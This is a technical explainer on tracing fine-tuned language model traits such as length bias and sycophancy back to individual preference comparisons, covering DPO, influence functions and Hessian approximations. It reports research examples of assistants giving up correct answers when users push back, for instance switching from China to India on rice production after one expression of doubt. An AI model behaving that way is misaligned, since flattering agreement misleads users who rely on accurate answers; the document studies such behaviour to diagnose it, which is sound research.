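# Tracing a Fine-Tuned Model's Traits to Individual Preference Comparisons

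## What does it mean for one comparison to cause a trait?

Developers build a chat assistant in stages. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example responses. Preference training, which usually comes next, trains it on comparisons. A comparison, or preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The labels come from people or from another model. Preference training generally makes assistants more useful, but it can also leave them with traits nobody intended, such as wordiness or a tendency to agree with mistaken users. Researchers in training data attribution try to connect a model's behavior to the examples it learned from. For preference training, that means finding which comparisons, among what may be hundreds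 of thousands, produced a given trait.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Suppose the prompt is a question about the health benefits of regular exercise, an example that Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) use in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to illustrate length. One response names three benefits in ten words: a healthier heart, stronger muscles, less stress. The other makes the same three points in about forty words and also mentions jogging, cycling and cortisol. A labeler picks the longer one. The comparison records this preference but not the reason for it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, call this "attribution ambiguity". In their example, the preferred answer cites primary sources, explains them more clearly and is also longer, and the label doesn't show which of these differences training should reinforce.

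Most preference training turns such labels into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a labeler choosing $y_c$ over $y_r$ depends only on the difference between the two scores, the margin $m$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma(m), \qquad m = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

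The training loss for one comparison is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The size of the loss's slope, $\sigma(-m)$, determines how strongly the comparison changes the model. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.88 at −2 and 0.12 at 2, so a comparison that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin has almost no further effect.

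Developers commonly use this loss in two ways. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the older one before presenting its own. In the older method, developers first train a reward model, often the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. Then, during reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and updates make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty, weighted by a constant $\beta$, keeps the language model close to where it started. A trait can enter through the reward model and grow during reinforcement learning. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which this procedure greatly amplified a slight length skew in the comparisons.

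Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. They started from the fact that the reinforcement learning problem has a known best solution for any given reward, and solved that equation for the reward. The answer is $\beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The extra term is the same for both responses, so it drops out of the margin:

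$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right].$$

This margin goes into the same loss as before. The language model therefore serves as its own reward model, with the log-ratio as its implicit reward. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. But the step also changes weights that the model uses for every other prompt, so a comparison about exercise can alter an answer about tax law.

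### Measuring length bias and sycophancy

Length bias means favoring a longer response when the added length does not make it better. Counting words is not enough to detect it, since longer answers are often more complete. In MultiPref, a set of human comparisons that *BA-DPO* (2026) analyzes, responses with at least 1.5 times as many words as the alternative win 73% of the time, presumably in some cases because they are better.

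Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated length by having a language model rewrite responses so that they differed mainly in verbosity. They then had reward models and other automated judges score both versions. The more verbose version scored higher in 60.1% of pairs, a share they call the skew rate. They also collected three human judgments per pair and computed a miscalibration rate, the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree. They needed the miscalibration rate because people sometimes prefer the longer version, so a model's skew rate should match the human one.

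A finished language model writes responses instead of scoring them, so evaluators usually have a judge model compare its answers with another model's. The judge may have a length bias too. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) corrects for this with a method from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The method fits a Bradley-Terry model to the judge's verdicts with relative response length as an additional term, so that the part of a win associated with length does not count toward the evaluated model's score.

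Sycophancy, meaning agreement with or flattery of the user at the cost of accuracy, is harder to pin down. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested for it in four ways:

- whether feedback on a text becomes warmer when the user claims to like it
- whether the assistant abandons a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?"
- whether a user's tentative wrong guess lowers accuracy
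- whether the assistant repeats a user's false attribution of a poem

In one of their examples, an assistant correctly names China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologizes and switches to India after the user expresses doubt once.

All of these tests have a known right answer or a neutral baseline. Ordinary conversation often has neither, and agreeing with the user may be correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. Its automated grader first judges whether the user's claim is valid, and flags a response only if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correction.

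The measured effect of preference training on a trait can depend on the test. OLMo 3 is an open model family whose developers published the training data and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can measure it before and after preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, challenged the 7-billion-parameter version on mathematical and medical questions with escalating rebuttals. The rate at which it gave up correct answers rose from 60.5% after SFT to 63.8% after DPO. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used multiple-choice questions and a single challenge in one of 11 wordings, and found that the rate rose from 12% to 32% between the same two stages. Both tests count correct answers lost under pressure, but the increase left for the comparisons to explain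 is about 3 points on the first test and 20 on the second, and neither increase includes the sycophancy the model already had after SFT, which came from other sources.

### Cause as the difference between two trainings

With a measure in hand, "this comparison caused the trait" gets a precise meaning. Train a model on the full dataset $D$ and measure the trait $T$. Train again without comparison $z$, change nothing else, and measure again. The effect of $z$ is the difference:

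$$\text{effect}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[T(\text{model trained on } D)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[T(\text{model trained on } D \setminus \{z\})\big].$$

A positive value means that the trait is stronger with the comparison than without it. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training runs. As Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, the order of the data and other random choices give a different model each time even on identical data, so a single pair of runs can show a difference unrelated to $z$. Because it averages over runs, the formula describes the comparison's expected effect on a newly trained model. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes what a newly trained model would do without an example from what the example did to one particular model that has already been trained. Someone investigating a deployed assistant probably cares more about the effect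 on that particular model, but most attribution methods estimate what a newly trained model would do.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence claim is incomplete until it specifies the behavior, the change to the data and the training process that follows. They tested this on a small image classifier for which they could compute influence exactly. Removing an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings of which examples mattered most, and the difference was not due to estimation error.

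Finding the comparisons that caused a trait by leaving each one out in turn and retraining would take too much compute. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, trained OLMo 3 7B on about 209,000 comparisons, and one run took about 40 GPU-hours. One run per comparison would take about 8.4 million GPU-hours. All the final training runs of the whole OLMo 3 series, including pretraining, used about 1.49 million, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). A single run for each comparison would also not be enough, because results vary with the random seed. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 runs, repeating everything with 50 random seeds, to get reliable leave-one-out effects for just 50 examples on a small GPT-2 model.

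In practice, researchers estimate the effect without retraining. They compute an influence score, typically from the gradients of an existing model, which approximates how the measured trait would change if one comparison had more or less weight in training. They then retrain to check the estimates for a few selected edits to the data.

### Displaying the trait, being mislabeled, causing the trait

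The counterfactual definition doesn't mention what a comparison looks like. This is easy to forget, because people searching for the source of sycophancy naturally read the data and look for flattery. A comparison can have any one of three properties without the other two. The examples below are invented, and their effects are stipulated because nobody could determine them by reading the text.

A comparison can display a trait without causing it. Suppose a user asks whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The chosen response lavishly praises the question, then correctly explains air pressure. The rejected one claims that water boils at 100°C everywhere. The label is right, because a flattering correct answer is better than a false one. If the reward model already scores the chosen response far above the rejected one, training on this comparison barely changes the reward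 model, and leaving the comparison out yields an equally sycophantic fine-tuned model.

A comparison can have the wrong label without causing the trait being traced. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the chosen response is "Sydney" while the rejected one is "Canberra". Training on this error may make the model somewhat worse at geography. But neither response is flattering or long, and removing the comparison from training doesn't change the model's rates of sycophancy and length bias.

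A comparison can help cause a trait that neither of its responses shows, even when its label is correct. Suppose a user asks how to reset a router, and the chosen response gives all five steps while the rejected one stops after three. Neither response is padded, but the better one is also longer, so a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding either completeness or length. If this comparison moves the reward model partly toward rewarding length, the final model will pad its answers slightly more than it would have without the comparison.

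The last case is a problem for anyone who hopes to clean a dataset by reading it, and there are signs that it occurs in real data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic, the gap was 14.5 percentage points when the user had made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points for invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. Agreement was therefore rewarded mostly when it was warranted. They point out that data which rewards validation for the right reason may still teach a broader link between agreeing and being preferred. They did not test this by retraining on edited data, and it fits less well with the votes they analyzed from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, where the gap for invalid moral claims was larger, at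 23.4 points. Blank and colleagues provide a more direct example. They found no overt sycophantic agreement in the comparisons that more than doubled OLMo 3's rate of it.

A correctly labeled comparison can also have a high influence score. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ranked HH-RLHF comparisons by their estimated contribution to length bias and had people re-examine the top 100. The reviewers judged 47 of those labels wrong, compared with 13 in a random 100, so the scores do help find errors. But they judged 38 of the top 100 correct. Some of those 38 may resemble the router comparison, and others may have been ranked highly because the estimate was wrong. Retraining could distinguish these cases, but checking the labels can't.

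### One comparison or many, removal or relabeling

The effect of a single comparison is usually tiny. Blank and colleagues' 20-point rise came from a preference stage with about 260,000 comparisons. If each contributed equally, it would account for less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, or about a hundredth of one answer on their test of 11,000 challenged answers. No feasible number of runs would detect an effect that small, even though the whole set has a large effect.

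The effects of individual comparisons also don't simply add up. If two nearly identical comparisons both favor padding, removing either one may change little because the other still trains the model to pad, while removing both makes a difference. Two comparisons can also matter only in combination. For this reason, *GUDA* (2026), a work on image generators, defines a group's influence by training without the whole group. Ranking examples one by one and taking the top of the list takes far less compute, but it ignores interactions between examples, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out. When a study reports that removing the 5,000 highest-scoring comparisons reduced a trait, the result applies to those 5,000 as a group, and any one of them may have been irrelevant.

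Removing a comparison also differs from relabeling it, which means swapping the chosen and rejected responses. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, removing a comparison with a margin of 2 takes away a pull of 0.12. Relabeling it takes away the same 0.12 and adds a pull of 0.88 in the opposite direction, for a total change of 1. That total is the same at any margin, so relabeling is always the stronger edit at that moment in training. The ratio between the two is largest for comparisons the model has already learned well. The stronger edit is useful if the label was wrong. Reversing the Australian comparison, for example, teaches the model that the capital is Canberra. Reversing the router comparison would also weaken its link between length and reward, but only by teaching the model that instructions with two steps missing are better than complete ones.

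## How is a comparison's influence on a reward model estimated?

An influence function estimates how a reward model would differ if a comparison were removed from its training data, without retraining the model. The technique comes from robust statistics in the 1970s and was applied to deep learning in 2017, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) recount in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Each comparison has a weight in the training loss. The method uses calculus to estimate how the trained model would change if one weight changed slightly, then extrapolates to estimate the effect of removing the comparison entirely.

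### Giving one pair slightly more weight

Suppose training finds the parameters $\theta^*$ of a reward model that minimize the average loss over $N$ comparisons:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z_i,\theta).$$

Now give one comparison $z$ some extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimizes $J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$, and call the new optimum $\theta(\epsilon)$. The slope of the loss is zero at an optimum, so for every $\epsilon$

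$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$. The first term becomes $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. The second becomes $\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$ plus a piece multiplied by $\epsilon$, which vanishes at $\epsilon = 0$. Solving for the derivative gives

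$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*).$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ gives the direction in which the comparison's own loss rises, and the minus sign appears because extra weight on the comparison moves the parameters the opposite way. The inverse Hessian sets how far they must move to bring the slope of the total loss back to zero, which is much further where that loss is nearly flat than where it curves steeply.

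People tracing a trait care about some measured quantity $f$ more than about individual parameters. The chain rule converts one into the other:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*).$$

This is the influence score. The quantity $f$ can be a validation loss, a margin or anything else with a usable derivative. A skew rate doesn't have one because it counts pairs and changes in jumps, so researchers use a loss instead.

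A comparison in the dataset has weight $1/N$, so removing it corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, and the predicted change in $f$ is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$. Adding a second copy gives the same prediction with the opposite sign.

### The gradient of a comparison

For the Bradley-Terry loss $-\log\sigma(m)$, the gradient is

$$\nabla\ell = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big[\nabla r(x,y_c) - \nabla r(x,y_r)\big].$$

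The bracketed term is the direction that raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor in front, one minus the sigmoid of the margin, is the probability the reward model currently assigns to the opposite label. It is the same $\sigma(-m)$ that set the strength of a comparison's pull in the previous section.

A comparison can therefore score near zero because the model already gives its label a high probability, as with the flattering but correct answer about boiling water. It can also score near zero because the difference between the two responses is unrelated to $f$, as with the two answers about Australia's capital.

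### Eight pairs, worked by hand

Suppose a reward model has a single parameter $w$ and scores a response as $w$ times its length. In each of eight pairs the responses differ by one unit of length, and labelers chose the longer one in six. The margin is $w$ in those six pairs and $-w$ in the other two. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

$$6\,\big(1-\sigma(w)\big) = 2\,\sigma(w), \qquad \sigma(w) = 0.75, \qquad w = \ln 3 = 1.099.$$

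The fitted model thus predicts that the longer response wins 75% of the time, as in the data. Every pair has the same second derivative, $\sigma(w)(1-\sigma(w))$, so the Hessian is $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$.

A pair whose chosen response is the longer one has a gradient of $-0.25$, so adding weight $\epsilon$ to it raises $w$ at a rate of $0.25/0.1875 = 1.333$. Removing the pair corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/8$, which gives a predicted change in $w$ of $-0.167$. This example is small enough to check by refitting. Five of the seven remaining pairs favor the longer response, so the refitted value is $\ln(5/2) = 0.916$ and the actual change is $-0.182$. The estimate is about 9% too small because it is linear in $\epsilon$, while the actual change in $w$ is not.

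Each of the two pairs with a shorter chosen response has more influence on $w$ than each of the other pairs. The model gives their labels only a 25% chance, so their gradient is 0.75, three times as large as that of the others. Removing one should raise $w$ by an estimated 0.5, but refitting raises it by 0.693, so the estimate has the right direction but is more than a quarter too low. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, each pair would have far less weight, and the linear estimate would be much more accurate for a single removal.

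A trait can be traced with a query pair that is held out of training and in which the shorter response is better. The loss on this query pair rises with $w$ at a slope of 0.75. A longer-chosen training pair therefore has an influence score of $0.75 \times 1.333 = 1.0$ on the query loss, and removing it should lower that loss by $1.0/8 = 0.125$. Refitting the model without the training pair lowers the query loss by 0.134.

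### What a positive score means

In the formula above, a positive score means more weight on the comparison raises $f$. If $f$ is a loss, the comparison is making the model worse on the query set. Min and colleagues use this convention and call comparisons with positive scores "negatively-contributing", a term that is easy to misread.

Other papers reverse the sign. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) defines the score by the effect of removing an example and so drops the minus sign. When $f$ is a loss, helpful examples therefore get positive scores. Grosse and colleagues keep the minus sign but use the log-probability of a response as $f$ instead of a loss, so examples that make the response more likely get positive scores. To interpret a list of top-ranked comparisons, readers need to know whether the score describes adding weight or removing it, and whether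 a high $f$ is good or bad.

### Damping and a simpler Hessian

Min and colleagues' reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, has about 42 million trainable parameters. Its Hessian would be a matrix of about 42 million rows by 42 million columns. At four bytes per entry, it would fill about 7 petabytes, which makes it impractical to store, let alone invert.

The derivation also assumes that training reached a unique minimum. Neural networks usually have many equally good parameter settings, and developers stop training before it converges. As a result, the Hessian can have zero curvature in some directions, which leaves its inverse undefined, or negative curvature, which makes the influence estimate meaningless.

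The usual repair has two parts. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the Hessian is

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[\sigma(m_i)\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\,\nabla m_i \nabla m_i^\top - \big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\,\nabla^2 m_i\Big].$$

The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps the first term, which never has negative curvature, and drops the second, which comes from the network's nonlinearity. In the eight-pair example the second term is zero, so the approximation is exact. Damping then adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry, which limits how far the estimate can move the parameters in directions that the data barely constrain. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. Doing the same with the eight pairs shrinks the predicted change from $-0.167$ to $-0.152$. A real network has many directions, and damping shrinks the estimated movement most in those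 with low curvature, so it can change the ranking of comparisons as well as the size of their scores.

Neither step takes much computation, but together they change what the score estimates. Grosse and colleagues explain that the damped version approximates the effect of changing one example's weight while keeping the model's parameters and outputs close to their current values. This effect is more local than the effect of retraining from scratch.

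### Adapters, and solving for the query first

Many reward models need a much smaller Hessian because developers train them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes the original weight matrices and trains a pair of thin matrices, called an adapter, alongside each. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained adapters with about 1.2 million parameters, or 0.12% of a 1-billion-parameter model. Even the Hessian for these adapters would take up nearly 6 terabytes. Computing influence over the adapters alone covers every trained weight if developers trained only the adapters, but misses any effect through the other weights if they trained the full model.

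Doing the calculation in the right order saves more computation. The formula multiplies $H^{-1}$ by a vector, and because $H$ is symmetric, that vector can be either the comparison's gradient or the query's. Starting with the query takes one large calculation, $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$, instead of one for each comparison. Each comparison then needs only its gradient and a dot product with the result.

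The crudest shortcut, gradient similarity, skips the inverse and takes the dot product of the two raw gradients. This treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. Grosse and colleagues found that it matched the damped target less closely than methods that estimate the curvature. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found that, on their reward model, gradient similarity was better than the influence function at identifying the most helpful comparisons, but no better than random choice at finding harmful ones.

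### Conjugate gradients

The conjugate gradient method finds $x = (H+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$ without building $H$. It minimizes the bowl-shaped function $\tfrac12 x^\top(H+\lambda I)x - \nabla f^\top x$, whose lowest point is this solution. Each step moves to the lowest point along one search direction, then picks a new direction that doesn't undo earlier progress. The method uses $H$ only to multiply it by a given vector, and differentiating the loss twice gives that product with computation comparable to an ordinary gradient.

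The conjugate gradient method would be exact after enough steps on the full dataset, but in practice people stop early and use samples. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias drew 20 new comparisons for each matrix-vector product, so the matrix changed slightly between steps, which the method isn't designed to handle. Grosse and colleagues note that conjugate gradients are uncommon in this field for that reason. Researchers have more often used LiSSA, another iterative solver, which tolerates sampling but often needs thousands of steps.

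Both solvers must start over for each new $f$. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias solved separately for each of 100 query pairs and averaged the scores. They could have averaged the 100 query gradients first and obtained the same averaged scores from one solve, apart from sampling noise, because the formula is linear in $\nabla f$.

### DataInf

DataInf, which Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DataInf*, avoids iteration. It first replaces the Hessian with the average of $g_i g_i^\top$ over the training data, where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, and handles each layer separately. Then it swaps two operations. The correct calculation averages these matrices and inverts the result, while DataInf inverts each one and averages the inverses:

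$$\Big(\frac1N\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \frac1N\sum_i\big(g_i g_i^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{N\lambda}\sum_i\Big(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + g_i^\top g_i}\Big).$$

The right-hand side contains no matrix inversion, and the score reduces to dot products between gradients. For a layer with $D$ parameters, computation scales with $ND$, compared with $ND^2 + D^3$ for the exact calculation, and memory scales with $D$ instead of $D^2$.

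For the eight pairs, the average squared gradient is $(6 \times 0.0625 + 2 \times 0.5625)/8 = 0.1875$. This equals the Hessian exactly, so the first replacement adds no error here. They are equal because the model's predicted 75% matches the data, and the replacement would be less accurate for a model that fits its labels badly. With damping at a tenth of the average, the correct inverse is 4.85, but the swap uses the average of the separate inverses, which is 9.66 because the six small gradients have very large inverses. DataInf would therefore predict a change of $-0.302$, while the damped calculation gives $-0.152$ and refitting gives $-0.182$. The ranking of the pairs would stay the same because, with one parameter, the same factor multiplies every score, but with many parameters the ranking can change.

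Kwon and colleagues prove that DataInf's worst-case error grows with the square of a layer's parameter count, so they recommend it for small adapters. They tested it on RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough that they could compute the exact damped scores. DataInf's scores correlated with the exact ones better than scores from gradient similarity or 10 steps of LiSSA did, though the correlation generally fell as the adapters got larger.

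### EK-FAC

Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) does more computation up front to make later queries faster. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its block of the Gauss-Newton matrix has about 280 trillion entries. K-FAC, the older version, uses the fact that a layer's gradient is a product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. It assumes that these two vectors are statistically independent. Under that assumption, two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices describe the whole block, and inverting each of them inverts the block. K-FAC also assumes that different layers don't interact.

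EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but corrects the curvature along each one by re-measuring how much the gradients vary along it. The gradients for this step should come from labels sampled from the model's own predictions. For a reward model, that presumably means picking the winner of each pair with probability $\sigma(m)$ instead of using the recorded label.

Fitting EK-FAC takes two passes over training data and one decomposition per layer. The stored matrices use about three times the memory of a square layer's weights. After that, a new query needs only matrix multiplications. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, though only to one type of layer. They found it about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster when there are several queries. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*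 (2025) presents ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver and produces better scores than EK-FAC alone. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), credits this work with making influence functions increasingly practical for models with billions of parameters.

It is less clear how much the extra precision helps. Hong and colleagues tested very small networks on images of handwritten digits and found that better Hessian approximations consistently gave better influence scores. Most of the error came from the curvature sizes that EK-FAC corrects. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models of GPT-2 size and saw no clear benefit from the correction, so they used plain K-FAC. The two results may not conflict, because the second study used compressed gradients and tested something different, namely whether top-ranked examples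 contained a particular grammatical feature or fact.

### Compressing the gradients

Estimating influence requires computing a gradient for every comparison, regardless of what replaces the Hessian. For pretraining data, this can take as much compute as pretraining. Preference datasets are small enough to make it feasible, but the gradients are hard to store. In Min and colleagues' reward model, one gradient takes up 160 megabytes, and 100,000 of them would need 15.6 terabytes. Without compression, DataInf can't store the gradients, so it has to compute each one at least twice.

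Random projection reduces the number of entries in each gradient while roughly preserving dot products. Min and colleagues shuffled the 42 million entries, multiplied each by +1 or −1 at random, divided the list into 65,536 bins of about 640 entries, and summed each bin. Because they used the same shuffle and signs for every gradient, the dot product of two compressed gradients includes the product of each original entry and its counterpart, unchanged. It also includes products of mismatched entries, but these have random signs and tend to cancel.

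Compression reduced each gradient to 256 kilobytes and the whole set to 24.4 gigabytes. For 100,000 comparisons, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. In the sycophancy experiment, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93. Because the compressed gradients stay on disk, testing another trait requires little more than computing gradients for the new query set.

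Projecting each gradient with a dense random matrix of this size would require all of the matrix's nearly 3 trillion entries. *GraSS* (2025) describes alternatives that need less computation, including a fast transform used in the attribution method TRAK and a projection, LoGra, that uses the product structure of each layer's gradient.

Compression that preserves the dot products between gradients can still distort influence estimates. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out that inverting the curvature matrix can magnify small errors, and shows that the amount of damping affects how much gradients can safely be compressed. This problem applies most directly to methods that build the curvature matrix from compressed gradients and then invert it. DataInf's formula uses only dot products, which may be why compression affected its estimates so little.

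### The query set decides which trait the scores trace

Everything so far leaves $f$ open, and the same training pair can get opposite scores from different choices. In the eight-pair example, each column below gives the influence scores for one kind of query set:

| Training pair | Shorter response better in every query | Longer response better in every query | Longer response better in 75% of queries |
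|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen | +1.00 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Shorter response chosen | −3.00 | +1.00 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are exact. If the query set has the same mix of labels as the training data, the fitted $w$ already minimizes the loss on it, so no small change to the training data can reduce that loss. If the longer response were better in only five of every eight queries, training pairs in which the longer response was chosen would score +0.17. A general validation loss therefore reveals a bias only to the extent that the training labels are more biased than the validation labels. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used a general set of 100 pairs drawn at random from held-out data. That suits their aim of finding comparisons that lower overall accuracy, but the scores don't identify any particular trait.

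Min and colleagues tested how the choice of query set affects influence scores on HH-RLHF. They changed 6.56% of the labels in a training set of 15,000 comparisons to favor the longer response, then checked whether high influence scores picked out those pairs. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly drawn altered pair scores above a randomly drawn unaltered one, with 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.800 when the chosen responses in the query set were the shorter ones and 0.202 when they were the longer ones. The second figure is almost exactly 1 minus the first, which suggests that the query set favoring length simply ranked the altered pairs as helpful, as it should. Min and colleagues offer a less simple explanation, that influence functions may pick up verbosity rather than quality. A query set combining both kinds of pair did less well than the shorter-response set but still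 detected altered pairs, as expected when only the training labels were altered.

A targeted query set can be small, with little improvement beyond about 50 pairs for length and about 100 for sycophancy. But the queries need to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took their short-answer queries from HelpSteer2, a dataset with more varied prompts and responses from a newer model, the AUC fell to 0.620.

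Query sets can also pick up properties they weren't meant to measure. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that scoring against a single example favors training data with similar wording over data with the same underlying behavior. Likewise, a set of short, good answers about cooking may give high scores to comparisons about cooking. It helps to use many queries that share the trait but vary in topic, and to contrast queries that differ only in the trait. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, take the difference between a training example's influence on "The boy hurt himself" and its influence on "The boy hurt herself". A preference pair already includes a similar subtraction, because its gradient is the difference between two responses. The cleanest queries for length would therefore be pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who rewrote responses so that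 they differed mainly in verbosity.

When $f$ is a loss, each query counts in proportion to $1-\sigma(m)$, so queries that the reward model already gets right contribute little, and a few that it gets badly wrong can dominate the scores. Setting $f$ to the average margin between the verbose and concise versions would count every query equally. Kowal and colleagues instead measure how strongly the model's internal activations point in a direction associated with the trait. For 1,000 training examples, this took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for an ordinary influence function, so a different choice of $f$ need not make the calculation much slower.

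## What changes when the trait belongs to the final model?

The scores in the previous section estimate how one comparison changes a reward model's loss on a set of query pairs. But users talk to the final language model, and a comparison can change the reward model's loss a lot while barely affecting how the final model answers. DPO has no separate reward model, so the same mathematics applies directly to the language model's weights. When developers instead train a reward model and then use it for reinforcement learning, the comparison affects the trait only through that second training run.

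### From a change in reward to a change in behavior

The reinforcement learning problem has a known best solution for any reward, which is the fact that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) gives it in this form:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

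Suppose extra weight $\epsilon$ on one comparison changes the reward of response $y$ at the rate $\dot r(x,y)$, and let $T(y)$ measure how strongly the response shows the trait. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[T(y)] = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(T(y),\,\dot r(x,y)\big).$$

The covariance is taken over responses that the final model writes. A comparison strengthens the trait only if it tends to raise the reward of these responses more when they show the trait more strongly. If it raises the reward of every response to a prompt equally, the trait does not change. The reward model's query loss instead depends on a fixed set of responses, some of which the final model may never write.

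In the previous section's example of eight length pairs, removing one pair in which labelers chose the longer response lowered $w$ from 1.099 to 0.916 and the query loss by 0.134. If the starting model writes a short answer and an answer one unit longer equally often, and reinforcement learning reaches its best solution, then with $\beta = 1$ the final model writes the longer answer 75% of the time, or 71.4% without the pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so 99.998% of the time, or 99.990% without the pair. The pair's influence on the reward model is the same in both cases, but removing it changes the final model's behavior by 3.6 percentage points with $\beta = 1$ and by less than 0.01 points with $\beta = 0.1$. Real runs stop before the best solution, so the formula is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

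### The gradient of one DPO pair

In DPO the margin $m$ comes from the language model's implicit reward, $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of $\log\pi(y_c\mid x)$ and $\log\pi(y_r\mid x)$. The gradient of the loss on one pair is then

$$\nabla\ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_c - g_r).$$

If $f$ is the DPO loss on a query pair $q$ and the identity matrix stands in for the inverse Hessian, the influence score becomes

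$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)\,\sigma(-m_q)\,(g_c-g_r)^\top(g_c^{q}-g_r^{q}).$$

The factor $\beta^2$ scales every score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. But $\beta$ also appears in the margin, where it determines how far the model has to move before a pair's pull on it fades. A margin of 2 reduces the pull to 0.12. With $\beta = 0.5$, the model reaches that margin once the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown about 55-fold relative to the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds have to grow about 485 million-fold. As a result, many more pairs are still pulling on the model when training ends.

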